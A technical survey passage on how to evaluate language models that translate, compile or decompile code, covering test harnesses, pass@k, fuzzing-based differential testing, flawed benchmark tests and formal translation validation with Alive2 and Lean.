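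Ashok and colleagues gave GPT 6 Sol, a commercial model, the missing constants and the assembly of a call to each function, which shows how the arguments are passed. The functions were compiled at `-O2`, a common optimisation level. Depending on the processor, the pass rate rose by 10 to 26.5 percentage points on functions that read stored constants and by 9.8 to 19.1 points on functions with mixed parameters. The model was the same in both runs, so the failures that the added information fixed were due to its absence. A model that compiles from C doesn't have this problem, because it receives the full declaration.

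The harness must also compare the right parts of memory. If it read only the second number that `factor` writes, it would miss the errors at 3 and 8. If a function returns a pointer, the harness should compare the data at that address, since the address itself can change from run to run. The harness should also ignore some values. For example, about 114,000 ExeBench functions are declared to return a value but contain no `return` statement, so a test that uses the value relies on undefined behaviour.

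For floating-point results, a common rule accepts a candidate's value *x* if |*x* − *y*| ≤ *a* + *r*|*y*|, where *y* is the expected value, *a* is an absolute tolerance and *r* is a relative tolerance. With *a* = 0 and *r* = 10⁻⁹, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) count as equal even though rounding makes them differ slightly. With *a* = 10⁻⁶, a function that always returns 0 passes whenever the right answer is within a millionth of 0. The harness also needs a rule for NaN, the value that marks an undefined result such as 0.0/0.0. NaN is not equal to itself, so a plain comparison rejects a candidate that correctly returns it.

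Some small numerical differences are real translation errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested LEGO-Compiler, their system for compiling C with a language model, some of the compiled programs did part of a calculation at the wrong precision, and the error built up.

Testers also have to choose a time limit. Mächtle and colleagues stop any candidate that runs for more than two seconds and count it as wrong. A limit that suits short functions on a fast machine may be too strict for code run in a simulator, as in LEGO-Compiler's tests for RISC-V processors.

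The expected results may also be unreliable. Shypula and colleagues found that ExeBench's original functions often did not reproduce the stored outputs, so they recomputed them. They also ran every function twice to find those whose results vary, which can miss rare variation. Without this check, a correct candidate could fail by chance.

### Scoring several attempts with pass@k

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. The measure *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* candidates passes all the tests. To estimate it, the evaluator generates *n* candidates for a source program, where *n* is at least *k*, counts the number *c* that pass, and calculates:

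pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failing candidates. Suppose a model writes ten candidates and three pass:

- pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1)/C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30
- pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92

For *k* = 1, the formula is *c*/*n*. If fewer than *k* candidates fail, every choice of *k* candidates includes a success, so pass@k is 1. The evaluator averages the result over all the source programs.

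A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ, gives 0.83 for pass@5 in this example. It treats the observed pass rate of 0.30 as if it were exact, and on average its estimate is too low.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different values of pass@5. If one model can handle every program but does so unreliably, with three of its ten candidates passing for each, its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@5 is 0.92. If all ten of another model's candidates pass for 30% of the programs and none pass for the rest, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 0.30.

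### Choosing the right candidate

A high pass@5 helps only a user who can tell which candidate is right. On HumanEval-Decompile, Mächtle and colleagues generated 100 candidates per input with LLM4Decompile. At least one passed for 92.7% of the inputs that had any compilable candidate. Picking a compilable candidate at random gave a correct one 68.2% of the time. Picking the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, the best rule that did not run the code, raised this to 73.3%, a gain of 5.1 points out of a possible 24.5.

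Running the code helped much more on ExeBench. Mächtle and colleagues chose among candidates by executing them and reached 86.3%, against a maximum of 86.8%. This method requires known pairs of inputs and outputs, which people who analyse unfamiliar binaries rarely have.

Such users can still compile each candidate and compare the result with the original machine code. Shypula and colleagues did this at `-O2` with 32 candidates per function. A single attempt was correct for 59.1% of functions. Choosing the candidate with the most similar bytes raised this to 81.1%, and a second model trained to compare machine code raised it to 83.9%. At least one candidate passed for 88.3% of functions, so comparing machine code achieved most of the possible improvement. This method works best if the user knows which compiler produced the original.

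Someone who uses a model to compile C can run the source program on as many new inputs as they like and discard candidates that disagree with it. But an evaluator should not use the same tests to choose a candidate and to score it. According to *Echo* (2026), the standard protocol for two small decompilation models, SLaDe and ForkLift, does this with five candidates. Their scores are therefore in effect pass@5 and are not comparable with those of a model that had one attempt.

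If a translation fails, LEGO-Compiler returns the errors, including failed tests, to the model and lets it try again up to five times. The resulting pass rate therefore measures how well the model performs with feedback from the tests.

### Scores for compiling to assembly

The main published scores for compiling C or LLVM IR to assembly with a language model date from 2025. Zhang and colleagues counted assembly errors on CompilerEval, a set of 20 C routines, mostly numerical. Fang and colleagues used NeuComBack, whose harder half consists of 151 loop-heavy programs from a compiler benchmark. All the scores in this table are for x86 processors, including 64-bit ones.

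| Test set | Model and method | Source language | Repair rounds | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompilerEval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | C | none | 27.9% |
| NeuComBack, 151 programs | DeepSeek-R1 | LLVM IR | up to 2 | 45.7% |
| NeuComBack, 25 of the 151 | DeepSeek-R1, improved prompt | LLVM IR | up to 2 | 64.0% |
| ExeBench, 2,000 functions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct translation | C | up to 5 | 95.2% |
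| ExeBench, 2,000 functions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, LEGO-Compiler | C | up to 5 | 99.7% |

LEGO-Compiler divides a function into blocks, has the model translate each one and joins the results. It is designed to produce correct code rather than fast code, and it keeps local variables in stack slots, as compilers do with optimisation off. On a harder selection of 1,996 ExeBench functions, it passed on 99.1% for x86, 96.7% for ARM and 94.6% for RISC-V when used with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

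The 99.7% on ExeBench overstates how close the problem was to being solved. LEGO-Compiler correctly translated only 25 of 40 programs from Csmith, which generates random C code to expose compiler bugs. Direct translation got 4 right. One mistake came from storing the constant `0x56671485` in a 16-bit variable. A C compiler normally keeps the lowest 16 bits, but the model wrote an instruction that tried to move the whole number. ExeBench has many short functions and fewer such cases.

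Fang and colleagues changed the array values in their loop programs so that incorrect code is less likely to pass by accident. The original benchmark fills many arrays with a single repeated value, so a program that reads the wrong element can still give the right answer. They replaced these values with pseudorandom ones from a fixed seed, which vary across the array but are the same on every run.

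The paper also compares speed against Clang's `-O3`, a high optimisation level. After two rounds of optimisation with the improved prompt, 14 of the 25 test programs were both correct and faster than Clang's version. With only 25 programs, each one changes the result by four percentage points. For ARM, the abstract gives 58% correct, but the results table gives 72%.

These figures are dated. The strongest models in the table came out in early 2025, and GPT-4o, an older model, passed on only 2% of the programs, compared with 45.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Current models would probably do better, but the 2026 studies described here test other translations, such as GIMPLE to LLVM IR and machine code to C.

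## What can a program that passes every test still get wrong?

A candidate can pass every test and still give wrong results on inputs that the tests leave out. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, describe a case from ExeBench. The function `decode6` takes the number of a cell in a grid and works out the cell's column `x` and row `y`. The numbering fills one vertical band of six columns after another, and the last band takes whatever columns remain. With comments added, the function is:

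```c
void decode6(long v, long width, long height, long *x, long *y) {
  long D = 6;                      /* width of this cell's band */
  long col = v / (height * 6);     /* number of this cell's band */
  long maxcol = (width - 4) / 6;   /* number of the last band */
  if (col >= maxcol) {
    col = maxcol;
    D = width - maxcol * 6;
  }
  long w = v - col * height * 6;   /* position within the band */
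  *x = col * 6 + w % D;
  *y = height - 1 - w / D;
}
```

Two systems based on language models decompiled this function and passed all ten of its ExeBench tests. One was SK2Decompile, which rewrites the output of Hex-Rays, a conventional decompiler. With the original variable names restored, the body of its version is:

```c
  long D = 6;
  long col = v / (height * D);
  long maxcol = (width - 4) / D;
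  if (col >= maxcol) {
    col = maxcol;
    D = width - maxcol * D;
  }
  *x = (v - col * height * D) % D + col * D;
  *y = height - 1 - (v - col * height * D) / D;
```

In the original, 6 is the width of a full band and `D` is the width of the band that contains the cell. SK2Decompile's version uses `D` for both, which makes no difference unless the cell is in the last band and `D` is no longer 6. Here is the calculation for cell 100 in a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high. Integer division drops the remainder, and `%` gives it.

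| Step | Original | SK2Decompile's version |
|---|---|---|
| Band of cell 100 | 100 / 48 = 2 | 100 / 48 = 2 |
| Last band | 12 / 6 = 2 | 12 / 6 = 2 |
| `D` | 16 − 12 = 4 | 16 − 12 = 4 |
| Cells in earlier bands | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
| Position in the band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| `x` | 2 × 6 + 4 % 4 = 12 | 2 × 4 + 36 % 4 = 8 |
| `y` | 7 − 4 / 4 = 6 | 7 − 36 / 4 = −2 |

The grid's rows run from 0 to 7, so row −2 does not exist. The same mistake affects all 32 cells in the last band, a quarter of the grid.

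None of the ten tests reaches the last band. Their arguments all lie between 0 and 124, and when the three arguments are similar in size, the cell is usually in an early band. For example, if all three are 60, the cell is in band 0 and the last band is band 9.

The other system, LLM4Decompile, made a different mistake. Its version checks whether `v >= maxcol * height * 6` instead of dividing `v` to find its band, and this multiplication can overflow. Liu and colleagues give the example of cell 0 in a grid 10¹⁰ columns wide and 10⁹ rows high. The product is about 10¹⁹, but the largest `long` is about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, so the result wraps round to a negative number. The code then treats cell 0 as part of the last band and returns a row of about −2 × 10¹⁸.

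SK2Decompile's version agreed with the original on 70 of 100 further inputs, and LLM4Decompile's agreed on 66. The versions produced by the two conventional decompilers, Hex-Rays and Ghidra, agreed on all 100.

### How Decompile-Diverge finds differences

The further inputs came from Decompile-Diverge, the tool that Liu and colleagues built for the study. It combines differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and flags any difference, with fuzzing, which generates the inputs automatically. It works in five steps:

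1. The tool writes a driver, a small program that turns a file of bytes into arguments for the original function.
2. A fuzzer called AFL++ runs the original on an input, changes some of the bytes and runs it again. It keeps the inputs that reach new code and makes further inputs from them.
3. The tool compiles each candidate and runs it on the saved inputs.
4. One build of the candidate includes AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it accesses memory that it shouldn't. This build detects crashes and hangs. A second build records the return value, the bytes written and the global variables.
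5. The candidate matches only if it agrees with the original on every input.

The comparison leaves out registers, the stack and the heap, because their layout can change when a program is linked again. It also masks pointer values.

Liu and colleagues tested eight systems in nine configurations. Some rewrite a conventional decompiler's output, and others translate assembly directly. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, was tested both ways. The functions came from four existing test sets, open-source libraries on GitHub, and projects with known security vulnerabilities.

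Across the three existing sets that come with tests, 12,133 candidates passed every supplied test. Of these, 4.9% disagreed with the original on at least one generated input, and in 77% of those disagreements the output changed without a crash. Nova, a model that translates assembly, had the highest rate, at 13% of its passing candidates on HumanEval-Decompile.

The supplied tests also did not reveal a difference between systems. On HumanEval-Decompile, LLM4Decompile's code passed these tests for 85% of functions and Ghidra's for 81%. On the generated inputs, LLM4Decompile's code behaved differently from the original for 15% of functions, compared with 1% for Ghidra's.

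These results probably miss some errors, because a candidate that matched on every generated input could still be wrong in a branch that none of those inputs reached. The inputs covered an average of 93% of the branches in each ExeBench function, but only 82% in the GitHub functions and 74% in those with known vulnerabilities. Longer fuzzing runs barely increased coverage.

### Higher build rates and lower agreement

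The GitHub functions came without tests. For 291 of them, the table shows the percentages for which each system's code compiled, agreed with the original on every input, and differed on at least one. Any small mismatch is due to rounding.

| System | Input | Compiled | Agreed | Differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | machine code | 75 | 74 | 1 |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra's output | 90 | 62 | 28 |
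| DeGPT-Qwen | Ghidra's output | 74 | 69 | 5 |
| Hex-Rays | machine code | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays' output | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays' output | 80 | 71 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | assembly | 41 | 28 | 13 |

LLM4Decompile raised Ghidra's compile rate from 75% to 90%, but the rate of full agreement with the original fell from 74% to 62%. For 77 functions, only Ghidra's version agreed with the original, compared with 42 for which only LLM4Decompile's did. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002).

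Liu and colleagues trace many of the errors to invented details. If a conventional decompiler cannot recover a type or a name, it prints a placeholder, such as `undefined4` for an unknown four-byte value. The placeholder often stops the code from compiling, but it shows the reader that something is missing. Most of the model-based systems replace such placeholders with specific types, fields or function calls, which make the code easier to read but may be wrong.

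Among GitHub candidates that compiled, 53% of those with an invented field, type or function call differed from the original, compared with 20% of the rest. This doesn't prove that the inventions cause the errors, because difficult functions may lead to more of both, though the gap remained among functions of similar length. DeGPT-Qwen, which edits Ghidra's code in place and removes only 16% of the placeholders, had results close to Ghidra's.

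### Crashes that disappear

People often decompile software to look for security flaws, so a decompiler should preserve those flaws. Liu and colleagues collected 287 C functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and tested each one with inputs that triggered the flaw. They recorded a "Crash Absence" if the original crashed on such an input and the decompiled version did not.

Suppose a function copies `n` bytes into a 16-byte buffer without checking `n`. An input with `n` = 20 overruns the buffer, and AddressSanitizer stops the program. If a model adds the check `if (n <= 16)`, or declares a 32-byte buffer, the same input no longer causes a crash. An analyst who then fuzzes the recovered code will not find the flaw.

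LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of the 287 functions, and the crash disappeared in 25 of them. With GLM-5.2, which worked from assembly, the crash disappeared in 11 of 66. It never disappeared in Ghidra's output, although only 30% of that output compiled. A test that checked only for the crash would also miss some errors, because ten of LLM4Decompile's candidates still crashed but changed an output or a global variable.

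A missing crash may or may not count as a failure to preserve behaviour, depending on the source language. In C, writing past the end of a buffer is undefined behaviour, so under refinement the generated program need not crash even if the source program does. But a decompiler's source program is machine code, in which the write has a definite effect. An evaluator of decompilers therefore has good reason to count a missing crash as an error, whereas an evaluator of a C-to-LLVM translator would exclude the input that causes the overflow.

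### What a run of passes proves

Passing ten tests says little about how often a candidate is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that it disagrees with the source program on a randomly chosen input. If the test inputs are independent, the probability of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests passed, with no failures | Highest plausible disagreement rate |
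|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

For large *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, so ruling out an error that affects one input in a million takes about three million tests. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the general formula, which replaces 0.05 with any chosen error rate. The problem is familiar in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero.

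The limit applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the tests. For `decode6`, ten passes would put the disagreement rate at 26% or less, but the two rewritten versions disagreed on 30% and 34% of the generated inputs. The 26% limit doesn't cover those inputs because the ten tests came from a narrower range.

The formula also fails for most fuzzing, because most fuzzers build new inputs from earlier successes, so the inputs are not independent. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimates designed for independent inputs systematically understate the remaining risk in this kind of fuzzing, because the probability of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer accumulates inputs that reach new code. An engineer who trusts such an estimate may therefore stop testing far too early.

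Researchers can estimate the chance that the next input reaches new code and use it as an upper limit on the chance that the input reveals a bug. A common estimate divides the number of code elements that only one run has reached by the total number of runs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that this estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. In the paper's example, the hundredth run takes a long, rare path, which raises the number of elements reached by only one run from 4 to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one such element, which gives 3 out of 100, or 3%.

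This method works only if the bug is in code that the tests have not reached. In the original `decode6`, the enormous grid that exposes LLM4Decompile's overflow takes the same branch as the ten supplied tests, so a fuzzer that tracks only the original's code could discard that input.

### More tests and lower scores

Researchers had already found that small test sets inflate scores when models write code from descriptions. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) extended HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. Its system, EvalPlus, used ChatGPT to write about 30 test inputs per task, then made many more by changing them slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in one attempt.

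| Model | Original tests | EvalPlus tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

The scores changed, and both CodeLlama models moved ahead of ChatGPT in the ranking. In one task, a function had to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The original tests happened not to expose this error.

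A small number of well-chosen tests worked almost as well as the full collection. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a set averaging 16.1 tests per task, chosen partly because they had exposed errors in other models' code. It scored 86.0% on tests chosen only to reach every branch that the full collection reached. Most of the additional errors were therefore in code that the branch-only tests had already run, but with inputs that did not expose them.

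EvalPlus also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One of them, a date checker, rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets. Such mistakes matter less for translation, where the new program is meant to reproduce even the source program's bugs.

### Varying the inputs

Fuzzing works poorly when most random bytes are not meaningful inputs. Binary search, for example, needs a sorted list, which random bytes rarely produce. In *DIFUZZI*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) have a language model write a generator that turns the fuzzer's bytes into suitable inputs. For binary search, the generator produces a sorted list of distinct integers and a number to find, which is only sometimes in the list.

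DIFUZZI checks that the generator compiles, runs it on 100 random byte sequences, and confirms that the original program finishes normally on each resulting input. If a check fails, the model can try to repair the generator a limited number of times. DIFUZZI then runs the original and the candidate on up to 1,000 different inputs, or for 60 seconds, and tracks which code each input reaches in both programs. For `decode6`, the first input to enter the wrong branch of LLM4Decompile's version would count as new coverage, even though the original's path was unchanged.

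DIFUZZI outputs a similarity score, the share of inputs on which the two programs behave alike, and treats them as equivalent only if the score is 1. When both programs fail on an input, the score counts this as agreement without comparing the causes, so it could miss a translation that replaces one kind of error with another.

Dristi and Dwyer tested DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. In half the pairs, the candidate was a copy of the original with one small change. In the rest, a person or a model had written it separately. DIFUZZI flagged every non-equivalent copy. Among the non-equivalent programs written separately, it flagged 92%, while three language models that judged the code by reading it flagged between 51% and 82%. Every counterexample that DIFUZZI reports is genuine, because it reports one only when the two programs behave differently when run.

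The researchers used the benchmarks' own tests to decide which pairs were equivalent, so the 92% does not account for errors those tests missed. DIFUZZI compares only return values and printed output. It also requires both programs to be in the same language, so it cannot yet be used to check a translation from C to LLVM IR.

### Varying the programs

Testing a candidate on more inputs reveals more about that candidate, but finding out whether a model translates reliably also requires more source programs. The random C programs that Näumann and colleagues generated serve this purpose. In *Kaizen*, Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026) rewrite existing scientific programs without changing their behaviour, then ask a model to translate each version from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors, to OpenMP, a standard that supports several kinds of hardware.

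Kaizen has 15 kinds of rewrite, such as renaming a variable, adding a branch that never runs or inserting a misleading comment. A correct translator should handle every version equally well. This is a form of *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether a change to the input has the expected effect on the output, in this case none. The rewrites also reduce the advantage a model gets from having seen a well-known program during training.

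One program, `lif`, simulates neurons that cannot fire again for a short time after firing. Kaizen added two unused variables just before the line `ref_time -= dt;`, which counts down this waiting period. The model correctly removed the unused variables but also deleted the countdown. Its translation passed on the three inputs the developers supplied. Kaizen generated new inputs with different numbers of neurons and time steps, and the translation failed on at least two of them, including one with only 1,280 neurons and a single step.

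One model correctly translated 43 of 92 rewritten versions of another program, `aidw`, while a second model correctly translated all 92. Because every version does the same thing, the first model's success depended on details that should not matter, or on chance. Testing only the original source could have made the first model appear to always succeed or always fail on this program.

Compilation was again a poor indicator of correctness. For `winograd`, a program used in image recognition, 94% of one model's translations compiled, but none matched the original on every generated input. Kaizen recorded no correct translations of `lif`, but this result needs more caution because the developers' own CUDA program also failed on some of the generated inputs.

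### Are the generated inputs fair?

A generated input may break a rule that the original programmer never wrote down. For example, binary search assumes that its list is sorted. It still returns a number for an unsorted list, but no sensible caller relies on that number. A candidate that returns a different one has changed the program's behaviour only on inputs that should never occur. This problem is especially likely with functions taken out of large projects, because such rules may be apparent only in the code that calls them.

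The objection matters for LLM4Decompile's version of `decode6`, whose overflow example is a grid with 10¹⁹ cells, more than a `long` can number. In any grid whose cells a `long` can number, `maxcol * height * 6` is at most the total number of cells, so the multiplication cannot overflow. The check then gives the same answer as the original's division, and the rest of the calculation is identical, so LLM4Decompile's version is correct for every cell in these grids. All 34 of its disagreements must therefore come from other inputs. The objection does not apply to SK2Decompile's version, which fails on an ordinary 16-by-8 grid.

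The study still counts both versions as divergent, and some of the 4.9% may resemble LLM4Decompile's case. Liu, Raff and Micinski describe their agreement rates as upper limits on agreement across all valid inputs, but this holds only if the generated inputs are valid.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by restricting the inputs. For 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, EvalPlus uses handwritten conditions such as `n > 0` and discards inputs that violate them. Kaizen relies on experts in each scientific field to define sensible ranges. DIFUZZI automates the check by requiring the original program to finish normally, and only 8 of about 459,000 inputs in its evaluation made the original fail. But a binary search also finishes normally on an unsorted list, so this check would not catch an input generator that doesn't sort its lists.

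Some values are hard to construct correctly. The numbers in a cryptographic key, for example, must satisfy mathematical relations, so filling its fields at random produces an invalid key. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*, translate programs from Go to Rust and build such values only through the libraries' public functions. They then compare the two programs on inputs from the projects' existing unit tests. This avoids most invalid inputs but cannot reveal errors that occur only on inputs outside those tests.

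Running the programs again helps when results vary from run to run. For the GitHub functions and those with known vulnerabilities, Decompile-Diverge counts a difference only if it appears in four further runs of both programs. Repetition cannot show that an input is valid, though, because a function that expects a sorted list can return the same meaningless answer every time it is given an unsorted one.

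### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. The clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix 500 reported problems in Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

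The engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix failed if it used another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One description covered one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that repaired three.

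OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones.

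Translation has no vague description that could mislead the model, but a harness can still check details that no caller uses. For example, C compilers often leave unused bytes between the fields of a struct, and a harness that compares two structs byte by byte may reject a correct candidate because those bytes differ.

Liu, Raff and Micinski scored 15,379 candidates with both the supplied tests and fuzzing. Of these, 3.9% passed every supplied test but differed from the original on a generated input. Another 1.2% failed a supplied test but agreed with the original on every generated input, so either fuzzing missed a real error or the supplied test was wrong. Shypula and colleagues found that ExeBench's functions often fail to reproduce their own stored outputs, which suggests that some of the tests were wrong.

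## When can equivalence be proved rather than tested?

Two wrong versions of `decode6` passed all ten of their tests because the tests left out the inputs that would have exposed the errors. A proof of equivalence covers every valid input. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, but tools can now do so automatically for many pairs.

*Translation validation* means proving, for one particular pair of programs, that the second refines the first. Checking one compilation is far easier than proving the whole compiler correct. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) put LLVM at about 2.6 million lines of C++ and considered a full proof impractical. The method also suits language models, because nobody knows how to prove that a model always translates correctly, but a validator needs only the source program and the candidate translation.

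### How Alive2 checks two functions

Alive2 takes two functions in LLVM IR and works in four steps:

1. It turns each function into logical formulas that describe its behaviour on any input. Every register gets two formulas, one for its value and one that is true when the value is poison.
2. It combines them into a single condition that is true for exactly those inputs on which refinement fails.
3. It gives this condition to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.
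4. If the solver finds such values, Alive2 reports them as a counterexample. If the solver establishes that none exist, the candidate refines the source program, within limits on loops and a few other features.

Suppose the source program computes `add i32 %a, %b` and the candidate computes `add nsw i32 %a, %b`. Both have the value (*a* + *b*) mod 2³². The source's result is never poison if the arguments are ordinary numbers. The candidate's result is poison if the true sum lies outside the range from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, a condition we can call overflow(*a*, *b*). Refinement fails when this is true:

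the source's result is not poison, **and** (the candidate's result is poison **or** the values differ)

The values never differ here, so only the poison formulas matter:

| | `add` becomes `add nsw` | `add nsw` becomes `add` |
|---|---|---|
| Source's result is poison if | never | overflow(*a*, *b*) |
| Candidate's result is poison if | overflow(*a*, *b*) | never |
| Refinement fails if | overflow(*a*, *b*) | never |
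| Solver's answer | *a* = 2147483647, *b* = 1, for example | no such input |

Adding `nsw` is therefore wrong. Removing it is safe, and the solver proves this without trying any of the 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, because the condition simplifies to something that cannot be true.

The same principle applies to larger functions, but they need more formulas. Alive2 also tracks memory and keeps a flag for immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero. At an `if`, it writes the result as a choice between the values from the two branches, so one formula covers both paths.

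### An error that running the code cannot reveal

A model can easily add `nsw` by mistake. Clang puts the flag on `int` additions but not on `unsigned int` additions, which C defines to wrap. Both types become `i32` in LLVM IR, so a translator has to keep track of which additions are signed.

Tests would usually miss this mistake because both versions compile to the same machine instruction, which wraps on overflow. Even a harness that ran all 2⁶⁴ pairs would find no difference. The error appears only when an optimiser relies on the flag, as it can here:

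```llvm
  %next = add nsw i32 %a, 1
  %bigger = icmp sgt i32 %next, %a
```

The second line checks whether `%next` is greater than `%a`. With `nsw`, LLVM may replace the comparison with "true", because it is false only on signed overflow, which the flag lets LLVM ignore. Without `nsw`, the comparison is false when `%a` is 2147483647, and the optimiser has to preserve that result. A candidate that wrongly adds `nsw` can therefore pass every test when a harness compiles it directly, then fail after optimisation.

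### What the proof leaves out

Alive2 checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. Suppose the source program adds `x` to a total `n` times, and the candidate returns `n * x` if `n` is at most 100 and 0 otherwise. If Alive2 unrolls the loop eight times, it checks no run long enough to expose the error. Raising the limit makes the formulas larger and the solver slower. Lopes and colleagues accept such missed errors to avoid false alarms. A counterexample from Alive2 is therefore stronger evidence than its failure to find one, at least for functions with loops.

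The solver can also run out of time or memory. It converts arithmetic into circuits of true-or-false values, and these circuits become very large for multiplication and division. For example, (*x* / *y*) × *y* is never greater than *x* for unsigned integers, because division drops the remainder, but Alive2 had not proved this for 32-bit numbers after two hours.

Alive2 checks one function at a time, so it cannot validate a change that moves work between functions. The 2021 version did not support the 80-bit floating-point numbers of x86 processors. It also simplified *undef*, an older kind of undefined value that can differ each time the program reads it.

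Finally, a proof depends on an exact account of what the code means, but LLVM's manual is written in English and has gaps. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five rules for how `select`, LLVM's version of C's `?:` operator, should treat poison, and found that different parts of the compiler followed different ones. Whether a rewrite was correct could therefore depend on the rule. They had to explain the problem to LLVM's developers and help them agree on a rule before either the compiler or the proofs could be right.

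### Checking the work of coding agents

Alive2 can also help evaluate models that write part of a compiler. In PeepholeBench, Xu and colleagues gave coding agents 19 tasks from LLVM's history. Each task began with a report that LLVM failed to simplify a short piece of IR, and the agent had to add the missing optimisation. The researchers then ran each modified compiler on test functions and used Alive2 to check whether its output refined its input.

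The researchers took 270 functions from the developers' tests and generated 18,673 variants by making small changes, such as replacing a constant, swapping `add` for `sub`, or adding and removing flags like `nsw`. Neither the developers' optimisations nor Sonnet 4.6's produced a wrong result on these variants, but Gemini 3 Flash introduced an incorrect transformation in 4 of the 19 tasks, GPT 5.4 in 5 and GPT 5.4 mini in 7. These counts include any task in which at least one of three attempts went wrong. Newer models have since replaced all four.

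Some of the errors were unjustified flags. For each of the three models that made mistakes, Alive2 reported two or three tasks in which the output was poison where the input was not. Another mistake involved `samesign`, a flag indicating that two numbers have the same sign. When the flag is present, an unsigned comparison can safely be replaced with a signed one. An optimisation that does this without checking for the flag changes the answer for −1 and 1, because −1 is a very large number when read as unsigned.

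Alive2 also accepted correct code that the developers' tests rejected. Those tests compare the compiler's output with expected text. One test adds eight copies of the same one-bit number. In one-bit arithmetic the total is always 0, and the agents' compilers returned 0 directly. The expected text was a longer calculation that counts the bits, so the compilers failed the test. Xu and colleagues proposed a change to LLVM that adopts the simpler result, and the developers accepted it.

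The figures leave out test cases on which Alive2 reached no conclusion, and the researchers dropped any task where these made up more than 10% of the total. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing agents, but the excluded code is likely to be the most complicated, so the reported error rates may be lower than those in optimisation work generally.

### Proofs written by a model and checked by Lean

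A proof assistant such as Lean can avoid some of Alive2's limits. A person writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This method can handle loops of any length, but writing the proofs by hand is slow.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave this work to a language model, GPT-5.5, in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*. Their system, Trivet, first writes the routine parts of the proof. It splits the problem into cases according to where undefined behaviour could arise and handles those in which the source program's behaviour is undefined. The model fills in the rest, using Lean's error messages to correct its mistakes. At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample, which Lean also checks. Trivet accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel approves it, no step is missing, and the model has not altered the two functions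 or the statement to be proved.

One of the test cases replaces a loop with a division. The source program divides `n` by `a`, then counts how many times it can subtract `b` from the result. The candidate returns `n / (a * b)`. With `n` = 100, `a` = 3 and `b` = 4, the loop starts from 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and 100 / 12 is also 8. To prove this for all inputs, the model needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here *q* is the number of subtractions so far and *x* is what remains:

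*q* + ⌊*x* / *b*⌋ = ⌊*n* / (*a* × *b*)⌋

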